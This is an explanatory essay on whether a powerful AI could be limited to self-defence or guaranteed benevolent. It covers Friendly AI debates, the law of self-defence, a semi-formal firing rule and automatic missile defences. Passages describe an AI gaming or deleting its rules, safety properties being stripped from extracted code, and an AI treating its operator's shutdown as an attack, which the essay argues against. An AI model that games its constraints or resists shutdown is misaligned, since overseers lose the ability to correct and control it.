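# Can a powerful AI be designed to act only in self-defence, and can any design be guaranteed benevolent?

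## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A defence-only AI is an artificial intelligence whose makers intend it to use force, physical or digital, only in response to an attack on whoever it protects. It would be like a gun that fires only when someone attacks its owner. Such a gun would make the owner safer, and the neighbours would have little to fear from it because no one could use it to start a fight. Some people hope for the same from AI that is as dangerous as a weapon. This hope matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, and for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of it.

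A powerful AI would have much in common with a weapon. Its owner could use it to shut down a power grid or steer a swarm of drones, and could gain a lot just by threatening to. People could also steal, sell or seize it.

Unlike a gun, an AGI would have to work out what counts as an attack. It could also plan, and preparations for defence, such as planting code in a rival's network, can look exactly like preparations for conquest. If it keeps learning after its release, the system that meets the first real attack may differ from the one its makers tested. Unlike a gun, it would also have to interpret its own rule. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, shows how widely interpretations can vary, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the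 middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with a workout. An order to "defend me" could be interpreted just as variously, from returning fire to disarming a neighbour who has done nothing yet.

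### The argument for a defence-only AI

The case for such a system needs five premises:

1. Someone can specify self-defence, that is, state exactly enough for a machine what counts as an attack and what counts as a permissible response.
2. Developers can instil that rule in a real system.
3. The system will keep to the rule even when it is capable enough to find ways round it.
4. Other people, including rivals who fear the system, can tell that it keeps to the rule.
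5. Nobody can remove the rule afterwards.

All five premises have to hold, at least roughly. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 per cent (0.9 to the fifth power). These figures are only illustrative, and the premises are doubtfully independent, because if nobody can state a rule exactly, nobody can check it either. Still, an argument can be weak as a whole even when every step sounds right. The premise about rivals is easy to overlook. An owner might be content with a defence-only AI that nobody else could inspect, but a neighbouring state would have to treat it like any other weapon.

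In 2011, users of the internet forum LessWrong argued at length about whether a capable system would keep to its rule, in a thread titled *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* One participant imagined an AI that exists to make as many paperclips as possible, with an added rule that it may make only 10,000 a day. It could delete the rule, build a second machine that lacks it, or make giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones. Another example in the thread involves two businessmen. One wants money and regards tax as an obstacle, so he looks for a legal shelter, while the other wants to pay tax and never looks. An AI that regarded its defence rule as the first man regards tax would have a reason to search for incidents that technically count as attacks.

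Other participants replied that designers can write limits into the goal, and one argued that a well-designed safeguard can cut the risk substantially, though none eliminates it. The whole exchange was about an imagined machine that maximises some quantity. It is not clear that today's AI works like that, so the paperclip story is better evidence of how the premise could fail than of how likely that failure is.

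Dustin Juliano raised a more direct objection to the premise that nobody can remove the rule, in a 2016 text that *On Controllability of AI* quotes at length. He supposed that somebody had already built an advanced AI and proved it safe. An attacker could run the program inside a simulated computer, extract its code, remove the safety properties and release a modified version that nobody could recall. Or another group could independently build an equally capable AI that never had any safety properties. Juliano presented this as a theorem, but it is closer to the observation that a proof about one program covers only that program. This is still a serious limitation for a defence-only AI.

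### Two rival claims

Some sceptics object that nobody can guarantee any design will behave as its makers intend. Others say that even a good design does not determine who will control the system.

A guarantee is an assurance that a system meets its specification, and it can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a judgement from tests. These differ greatly in strength, and much of the quarrel comes from people who have different ones in mind. In 2016 a reader of the blog Nintil commented on a post which held that nobody would ever prove a superintelligence friendly. Nobody is completely certain that anything people have built is safe, the reader pointed out, and yet the reader was very sure that the laptop in use at that moment would not burst into flames. Similar confidence in an AGI would be impressive. The blogger answered that engineers get their confidence in a bridge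 by calculating the loads and then designing for perhaps one and a half times as much. Doing that for a machine intelligence looked harder, since the machine might alter the very settings that were supposed to hold it back. (The blogger later added a note saying that he had become more optimistic.)

The claim about control would hold even if there were a perfect proof. Control is the practical power to instruct a system, retrain it, run it or switch it off, and different people may hold these powers. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in his *SIAI CV critique* of December 2005, expected the US government to take over any private project that succeeded. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, listed other ways a small, closed group could lose its AI: someone subverts its leaders, an outside party uses brute force, or a member defects for power,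 for reward or after a quarrel.

Neither claim implies the other. Even an AI proven to act only in defence could belong to a dictator, and it would protect the dictator from a popular uprising as reliably as from an invasion. That is one reason to want a benevolent AI instead, one that acts for the good of people in general and not merely as its operator instructs. But if a benevolent AI can refuse its operator, people have less control over it. *On Controllability of AI* presents this as a dilemma in which people either keep control, and may give malevolent orders, or give it up to the AI. The dilemma is hardest for someone who demands certainty of both complete safety and complete control, a combination Yampolskiy sets out to prove impossible. He accepts that a system with limited autonomy could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

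### Why a trained rule is not a lock

Developers now train AI systems on data, whereas people in much of the older debate imagined programmers writing an AI's goals into its code. A large language model, the kind of system behind most of today's leading AI products, consists mainly of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. A training program gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write about most subjects and reason about many, although no engineer has written code for any of them.

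The model mostly learns rules of conduct later. The developer decides how it should behave, gathers or generates examples of good and bad behaviour, and adjusts the same numbers to make good behaviour more likely. The model would learn a rule such as "use force only against an attacker" in this way. Researchers can find traces of some concepts inside models, but they can't yet read off a rule and confirm that it is complete.

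A mechanical lock blocks a gun's hammer whatever the shooter believes, whereas a trained rule changes how likely an AI is to take an action. The rule tends to be most dependable in situations that resemble the training examples, and a war would produce many situations that don't. An opponent may feed the model false evidence of an attack or persuade it to abandon the rule. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken or erase the rule.

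Developers also put ordinary software around a model, such as a program that blocks a launch command until a person turns a key. This is much closer to a lock than training is. But the software can apply only tests that somebody knows how to program, and checking whether an attack is under way is far harder than checking a key. A trained model, unlike such software, can apply a loosely worded rule to cases that nobody listed beforehand, though nobody can say in advance exactly how it will do so.

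### From robot laws to "Friendly AI"

People thought of building good conduct into machines before any machine could have used it. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942, contains three laws of robotics. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

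These would be poor laws for a defence-only AI. When one person attacks another, the first law forbids the robot to hurt the attacker and also forbids it to stand by. Asimov based many plots on such gaps. In "Little Lost Robot", the makers of some robots have left out the ban on standing by, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin realises that such a robot could put a person in danger and then not avert the harm, even though it was able to.

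The film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) comes closer to the defence-only idea. Klaatu, a visitor from space, explains that his people and their neighbours have created a race of robot police with absolute power in matters of aggression. He says the robots act automatically against an aggressor at the first sign of violence, and nobody can revoke their power. Klaatu in effect asserts all five premises without arguing for any of them. The plot is less reassuring. A nervous soldier shoots Klaatu on his arrival because he takes a gift for a weapon, a mistake that a robot policeman would have to avoid. The robots also remain under some control, since a woman later halts one of them, Gort, with a phrase that Klaatu has taught her.

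The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It refers to AI that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world, and that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he thought such solutions fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an advanced AI, so his plan relied mainly on the AI's goals.

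Yudkowsky saw the appeal of a flat ban on killing in the style of Asimov, since any exception might become a loophole. A defence-only rule makes such an exception. But he thought that stories of AIs twisting the wording of their instructions came mostly from projecting human motives on to machines. His ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had got the definition wrong. He described this ideal before considering any compromises, and it requires far more of a design than restraint in the use of force.

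Doubts about proof followed within a few years. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote a post titled "Friendly AI is Bunk". He thought the only serious approach was to define friendliness mathematically and prove that certain kinds of AI would always remain friendly. He also thought that nobody had come remotely close to doing this, and suspected that nobody ever would. *On Controllability of AI* quotes him as calling it "an impossible dream". *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gave a more formal result. It showed that mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity runs into Gödel incompleteness (the fact that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable). This limits what mathematics can establish about powerful algorithms, but it is not a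 theorem about friendliness. Legg once believed he had the outline of a proof that friendliness is unprovable, but according to Nintil the outline did not hold up.

Yudkowsky replied to people who called Friendly AI impossible in theory that such a claim "dares to quantify over every possible mind design" (quoted in the journal article *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*). He also distinguished two uses of the word "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." Legg's verdict on Friendly AI fits the second use.

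In 2001, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. By October 2010, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible. A proof applies to a physical computer only under assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those assumptions. A proof that a system will always pursue some goal is also of little use if nobody can express the fuzzy, everyday idea of safety as a goal. Goertzel also strongly suspected that general intelligence on affordable hardware requires a degree of unpredictability. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

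The argument from physics is the weakest of these because it applies equally to aircraft, which people fly in every day. The difficulty of defining the goal is a stronger objection, and better computers do not remove it.

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute's supporters disagreed about what to conclude. Many of the supporters held that building AGI without a proof of friendliness would very probably end the human race. Goertzel answered in the IEET essay that nobody had properly argued for this, and that researchers should build early, limited AGIs, study their behaviour and only then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He and Joel Pitt later proposed ways to improve the odds of friendliness, such as teaching an AGI ethics in stages and keeping the first rounds of self-improvement slow. They aimed at systems "significantly more likely than not"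 to be friendly. That is a low standard for a machine with the power of a weapon, though they did not present it as a high one.

Frank Ch. Eigler expressed a narrower hope in May 2016, also in the comments on Nintil. He wrote that nobody can eliminate research on offensive AI, so civilian groups should invest in AI that defends against it, and that it might be possible to assure the safety of such a system because defence is limited in scope. This partly answers Goertzel's complaint about fuzzy goals, because the designers would have to define only an attack and a proper response to it, rather than all of human good. How much easier that makes their task depends on how precisely anyone can define "attack".

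## What counts as self-defence, and can it be written as a rule for a machine?

Lawyers have been trying to define an attack for far longer than programmers, and their main text is *Article 51* of the Charter of the United Nations (UN). It preserves a member state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the UN Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that exercises it must report to the Council immediately.

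Article 51 does not define an armed attack or limit how a state may respond to one. Lawyers fill these gaps from customary law, often using the *Caroline* case. On 29 December 1837, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had carried arms and supplies to rebels fighting the Canadian government. Probably one American died. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used had to stay within the limits of that necessity. Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, later accepted the standard but disputed the facts.

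Webster's words are the most famous standard for striking first, and many lawyers now cite them as permission to strike just before an attack. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, points out that the history doesn't fit this use, because the rebels had already occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland weeks before the raid.

### Response, pre-emption and prevention

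Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, sorts defensive force by its timing. Clearly, a state may respond to an attack that is under way, even one that has done no damage yet. Once an attack is over, the state may still use force if the attack was part of a longer campaign. If no more attacks are likely, using force after the attack is an unlawful reprisal.

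Pre-emption means striking first against an attack that the defender believes is about to begin. Several scholars think it is permissible, but lawyers still disagree about whether the law allows it. Roscini argues that if it does, the attack must be imminent in the strictest possible sense, meaning that it is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything but force. Prevention means striking first against a threat that might arise later. Roscini finds no basis for it in Article 51 or in the general practice of states.

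Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that imminence is the wrong test, because a trivial border skirmish can be imminent while a much graver danger may become impossible to stop long before it is imminent. He would ask whether an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something equivalent, whether the alternatives to force are impracticable, and whether competent intelligence shows that force is required now. He would also accept a "last chance" strike on a state that is about to reach "strategic immunity", where attacking it would do too much harm. Oakley acknowledges that this is prevention. Kevin Jon Heller, whom Roscini cites, argued in 2025 that such a "last window of opportunity" test is not the law.

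Lawyers had to apply these categories when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) classed the strikes as prevention, which the Charter has never allowed, and judged that Iran's immediate response initially fell within Article 51. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that Iran had not been about to attack either country, even on the broadest understanding of imminence. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defended the strikes as lawful, while acknowledging that many legal scholars disagreed. A defence-only AI on either side would have had to decide what counted as self-defence before the first missile was launched.

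### When is an attack unjust?

The legal tests depend mainly on who used armed force and when. Philosophers add that the attack must be unjust, meaning that the victim is not liable to it. Someone who is liable to a harm has no right against it in the circumstances, and normally no right to fight back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) gives the example of a jealous man who tries to kill a rival, who can stop him only with a grenade. The attacker is liable to this harm, so the rival may throw the grenade and the attacker may not throw it back. A machine whose rule lacked this condition would defend a burglar against a householder who tries to stop him.

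Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to defensive harm. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a householder hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she aims a shotgun at him. On one view she is not liable, because nobody could blame her for the mistake. On another she is, because she knowingly chose to do something dangerous and it threatens an innocent man. An officer who orders a launch because of a false radar reading is in much the same position, and so is a defence-only AI that acts on false evidence. The people the AI wrongly targets may well be entitled to destroy it.

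Someone can exploit a self-defence rule by provoking an attack. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a man who wants to punch his rival insults the rival's mother, waits for the rival to raise a fist, and then punches him in "self-defence". The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan argues that someone who does this has no right to defend himself against the response he predicted. The owner of a defence-only AI could provoke a neighbouring state in the same way, and a rule that covered only the few minutes before the AI's attack would permit it.

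### Necessity and proportionality

Force must be necessary, even against an unjust attack. In law, this means that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. Roscini explains that a state need not have tried negotiation or sanctions if it could reasonably expect them to fail. In philosophy, it means that force must be the least harmful available way of stopping the attack, with harm to liable attackers counting for less than harm to anyone else.

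The defender may also be responsible for having few options. Suppose a man who owns a gun and a Taser destroys the Taser, and then has to shoot an attacker he could have stunned. Many people would say he has not met the necessity condition. A government that gave its AI only devastating weapons would be doing something similar, since the AI's mildest available response would then be lethal.

Proportionality forbids some responses even when nothing milder would work. For example, a woman may not use a flamethrower to prevent a slap. International law has two rival readings of proportionality. The quantitative reading compares the size of the response with the size of the attack. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) seemed to use it in the *Oil Platforms* case, when it found that mine damage to one American warship did not justify the United States in destroying two Iranian frigates and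 other vessels and aircraft. Under the purposive reading, which Roscini and most other scholars prefer, a response is proportionate if it does no more than is needed to stop the attack. A machine could apply the quantitative reading more easily, but that reading could deprive a victim of the only effective means of defence.

### Whose defence?

An AI might defend itself, its owner, a state or humanity. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument against letting it defend itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is an enemy may shoot, because he could be killed if he waits. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that a robot need not have self-preservation as a leading drive, or have it at all. It can approach, look again and hold its fire for longer, and a commander can sacrifice it. *The question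 of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020) states as a principle that autonomous weapons have no inherent right of self-defence.

Arkin compares robots with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should receive dignity and respect. He doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly, and he lists unsolved problems, including how to turn the laws of war into a form machines can use and how to tell combatants from civilians. He supports a moratorium on these weapons until someone shows that they are safe and effective. *Robots and Respect* follows two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. It concludes that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

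For a defence-only AI, Arkin's argument works when only the machine is at risk. When a system guards a city, any delay puts the city's people at risk, so the system has the same reason to fire early as the frightened soldier, even though it doesn't fear for itself. Arkin was also writing mainly about conduct within a war, and the ability to wait before firing doesn't settle whether to start one.

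If the AI protects its owner, the designer has to decide whether it also defends his property and his employees. If it protects a state, Article 51 already allows collective self-defence, so the list of protected parties can grow with every alliance. On a common philosophical view, anyone able to stop an unjust attack may do so, because the attacker's liability does not depend on who intervenes. Some philosophers hold that people must defend others when they can do so with little risk or sacrifice. A very capable AI could do this almost anywhere, so by this reasoning it would have duties almost everywhere.

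Such an AI would be close to a police force. It would have to watch everyone, decide who was in the right in each conflict, and intervene even when neither side had asked for help. Some philosophers hold that a defender needs the victim's consent, or at least must not override a valid refusal, but this is hard to apply when the victims disagree. The encyclopedia describes five adult children whose father is beating them. Four refuse help and one accepts, and many people think a neighbour may step in anyway. Article 51 suspends a state's right of self-defence when the Security Council takes effective measures, much as a citizen's right to use force gives way when the police arrive. An AI that defended all of humanity would take over the Council's role without its authority.

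### The rule in semi-formal terms

Put together, these conditions give a rule that a designer could at least write down. Let P be the set of parties the AI protects, A the suspected attacker, and r a forcible response. The AI may carry out r only if all of the following are true:

1. **Attack.** On the available evidence, the probability that A is making or about to make an unjust attack on a member of P, which P did not engineer, is at least p.
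2. **Imminence.** The attack has begun, or will begin within a time t too short for anything but force to work.
3. **Necessity.** Among the options that might stop the attack, none has a lower expected cost than r.
4. **Proportionality.** The expected harm to bystanders is at most a fraction k of the harm that r should prevent, and the harm to each attacker is at most m times what the attack threatens.
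5. **Stopping.** The AI stops using force as soon as any of these conditions fails.

The expected weighted harm of a response r is H(r) + (1 − s(r)) × L, where s(r) is the chance that r stops the attack and L is the harm the attack does if nothing stops it. H(r) is the harm that r itself does, with harm to a liable attacker multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1.

Suppose a victim can either kill his attacker, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or break the attacker's arm. A life counts as 1, the attacker's life is weighted by w = 0.5, and the harm of the broken arm is ignored. Killing then has an expected harm of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If breaking the arm has only a 0.1 chance of saving the victim, its expected harm is 0.9, and the rule allows killing. If it has a 0.7 chance, its expected harm is 0.3, and the rule forbids killing. Both results fit most people's intuitions.

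Small changes to the wording have large effects. Suppose three murderers attack one person, and the designer has included doing nothing among the AI's options. Killing all three carries a penalty of 1.5 and doing nothing carries a penalty of 1, so the AI would stand by. If the designer leaves out doing nothing, as the rule above does, the AI may kill any number of attackers to save one victim, because it checks proportionality separately for each attacker. Many philosophers find that unacceptable too, especially when the attackers are not fully to blame, but they have not agreed on a limit.

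The rule has five numbers, p, t, w, k and m, and neither law nor philosophy gives a value for any of them. Someone would have to choose the values or let training determine them.

### Five tests

A missile in flight is the easiest case because the attack has already begun. Lawyers then presume that peaceful options are inadequate, and that presumption is almost impossible to rebut. But a missile can be hard to identify, because a radar track might also be a test, a satellite launch or an airliner. The designer has to set p high enough to spare the airliner and low enough to stop the missile, and must decide whether the AI should intercept if debris will fall on a neutral town. The designer must also decide whether the AI may destroy the launcher, which is easier to justify if the launcher is being reloaded than if it could fire only once.

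It is harder to show that an attack is imminent when the missile is still being fuelled. According to Middle East Eye, imminence requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike, and a narrow time window in which to act. Fuelling is some evidence of intent, but crews also fuel missiles for exercises or because they fear an attack themselves, and they can drain them again. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, quoted by Oakley, allowed what he called interceptive self-defence once an attacker had committed itself "in an ostensibly irrevocable way". The designer would have to specify which visible step counts as irrevocable, and whether the AI must issue a warning before it fires. Whether the AI may fire also depends on its owner's defences, because hitting the missile on the ground is not necessary if interceptors are likely to stop it after launch.

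A cyber intrusion that has not yet harmed anyone may not count as an attack. The ICJ's *Nicaragua* judgment reserved the term "armed attack" for force that is serious in its scale and effects, while the United States treats any unlawful use of force as enough to qualify. Code that an intruder has planted in a power grid's computers might be meant for spying or for causing a blackout later. Force is usually unnecessary in such a case, and so fails the legal test of necessity, because the defender can usually remove the code. Roscini counts cyber defences short of force among the peaceful alternatives. If the AI strikes back, it may hit a hospital whose computers the intruder is using. The designer has to decide how certain the AI must be about who is responsible, and whether entering someone else's network counts as force. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons does not help with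 these decisions because it excludes cyberspace capabilities (extracts in Danzin, *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*).

Next, suppose a rival is training a stronger AI. It has not attacked and no attack is imminent, so a strike on its data centre would be prevention. Roscini's account rules this out. Under Oakley's test, much would depend on the rival's record and intentions. A hostile state with a history of armed attacks and a nearly finished superintelligence closely resembles an adversary about to reach strategic immunity. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, go further and would let AI lawfully authorise force against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call highly provocative. A designer who adopted it would have to accept that the rival could apply the same reasoning to the designer's own AI. The alternative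 is to forbid prevention outright and accept that the rule may one day forbid the only strike that could have worked.

The last case is the AI's own operator reaching for the off switch. If the AI belongs to P, most of the conditions are easy to meet, because the threat is immediate and the AI can't defend itself once it is off. Whether resisting counts as self-defence then depends on whether switching the AI off is unjust. Philosophers disagree about a related case, in which an engineer justifiably diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one workman. Some think the workman may kill the engineer to save himself, and others think he may not. It would be unwise to make a powerful machine's obedience depend on how that debate is resolved.

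Arkin's principle removes the machine's own survival from the rule, and the US directive requires that people be able to deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. But the rule still covers the owner's survival. Suppose a missile is approaching and the operator, who may be a traitor or acting under threat, switches the defences off. The AI could conclude that he is taking part in the attack. If the designer tells it never to treat a shutdown as an attack, anyone who captures the switch can disarm the owner. If the designer allows exceptions, the AI has to judge its own operators, and it will sometimes judge them wrongly. The first choice is probably safer for everyone except the owner, who usually pays for the system.

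### Can a machine judge imminence and proportionality?

*Computer says war* distinguishes two ways in which AI can enter a state's decision to use force: automated self-defence, and systems that support human decisions. Scholars object less to decision-support systems. Roscini accepts that AI could forecast whether a tense situation will become an armed attack, estimate whether an attacker will strike again, model civilian casualties, and find targets whose loss would end the attack soonest. It could do this faster than people, and without pride or a desire for revenge.

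Roscini's doubts concern the final judgement, where necessity depends on which alternatives are reasonable and proportionality on which effects are excessive. He thinks such notions would be very difficult to translate into code, and he cites work describing AI systems as unable to understand concepts or reason abstractly. That part of his argument is out of date, since a trained model can apply a loosely worded rule that nobody has coded. The more lasting difficulty is that experts disagree about the right answers, so a developer training a model on the Iran strikes would have to decide whether to label them lawful. There have also been few wars to learn from, and the states involved often hid their intentions.

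Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. Whether their use is lawful generally depends on how people programmed them and whether people activated them in the right circumstances. People therefore make much of the judgement before the attack, which suits a simple interceptor better than an AGI that might be on duty for years. Bill Boothby, whose 2025 article Roscini draws on, holds that an AI that may decide to use force would first have to demand that the attacker stop, or give a person time to do so, and that a person must be able to halt the response if the Security Council steps in. In a cyber attack there may be no time for either. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, writes from the just war tradition, whose tests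 include a reasonable prospect of success. As the title suggests, he worries not only about wrong answers but also about how relying on the machine affects people's judgement.

### A narrower rule

A designer could avoid most of these problems by limiting the machine to intercepting objects already in flight towards a defended area. Such a machine needs no theory of liability, because it destroys missiles without attacking the people who launched them. It also doesn't have to judge whether an attack is imminent, because the attack has already begun. It has no permission to act against a half-fuelled missile, a suspicious program, a rival's data centre or an operator at the off switch, because none of these is in flight. Israel's Iron Dome, which Roscini describes as having limited AI for threat analysis, interception decisions and the timing of launches, is roughly this kind of system.

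The rule still requires the machine to tell a missile from an airliner, which automatic air defences have sometimes failed to do. It also gives much less protection than the law allows. A state under attack may expel an invader, and after a series of attacks it may take a single larger action to end them. A machine that only intercepts must let the enemy reload and fire until the machine runs out of interceptors. It offers no protection against hackers, saboteurs or soldiers who walk across the border. Its owner might also feel safer attacking others, which is one reason neighbours may not regard even a purely defensive machine as harmless.

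The narrow rule works largely because it leaves so little to judgement, and a machine doesn't need general intelligence to follow it. People who want an AGI to defend them usually want it for threats that an interceptor can't stop. For those threats they would need the wider rule, which depends on five numbers that haven't been settled.

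## What have systems restricted to defence shown so far?

Since around 1980, navies and armies have used machines that shoot down incoming objects, so the narrow rule has a long record, much of it from three American systems. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles in the last mile or so of their flight. Patriot fires interceptor missiles to protect an area on land against aircraft and missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles so that the ship can defend itself and the ships around it. There is also a much shorter record from AI that finds flaws in software, which some developers try to restrict to defenders.

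### How an automatic defence decides to fire

The radar sends out pulses and receives echoes. A computer joins successive echoes that seem to come from one object into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and direction. It then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile, by comparing these measurements with ranges that engineers have set. A steep fall at more than a kilometre a second, for instance, rules out an airliner. The system may also transmit a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

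Phalanx applies the simplest test. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed lies between two limits, and whether it could hit the ship. If all three hold and the crew has selected automatic mode, the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second, and the radar follows the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF).

Aegis crews can write their own firing rules before a mission, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). A rule might specify a combination of speed, height, range, heading and identification friend or foe (IFF) response. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at any track that matches unless somebody stops it. A Patriot crew can choose between approving each launch and letting the computer launch unless they intervene.

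In all three systems, the computer only has to recognise a certain kind of object on a certain kind of path, as it would under the narrow rule.

### Why defensive weapons face a lighter review

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the forces receive it.

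The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. An operator must supervise the weapon, and its targets must be objects, not people. It must be defending an occupied base, vehicle or ship against an attack that leaves very little time or involves too many missiles to handle one by one. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The conditions suggest that these weapons are exempt because nobody could approve each shot in time, and because a supervised machine that fires only at objects near a base has fewer ways to do harm than one that searches for targets. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals.

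The exemption depends on how the forces intend to use a weapon, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify it in any other way. So the limit to defence is partly an order to the people who operate the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar restraint on Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although operators still make the final decision to strike. The restraint is largely a choice that the people who made it can change.

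According to Lawfare, the directive prohibits no type of system and only determines which ones need extra review by senior officials, although many people believe it bans autonomous weapons. It is unclear how often such reviews have taken place. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The same document notes that officials can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon declined to comment when DefenseScoop asked about particular weapons for its article *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

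### What the 2026 order has changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention the exemption for defensive weapons. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text, with its exemption, remains the public rule.

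Other documents may have mattered more. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 on adopting AI "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. But a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is hard to reconcile with a directive that lets supervised interceptors fire without a person's approval. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted, before the 2023 revision, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. A congressional primer reprinted by Danzin explains that human judgement over force does not require manual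 control of the weapon and can consist of deciding when, where and why to use it.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would make the human-judgement requirement law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS noted that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve.

The US military has been moving to approve counter-drone systems faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported a memo of 28 September in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewers to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. He also aims to cut the time for one kind of authorisation, for systems that have already passed their tests, from months to days or weeks. Drones are cheap and their makers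 change them quickly, so there is a good case for hurrying. But if weapons labelled defensive get less scrutiny, people who want to field a weapon quickly will have a reason to label it that way.

### When the crew was wrong

In the worst accident involving one of these systems, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

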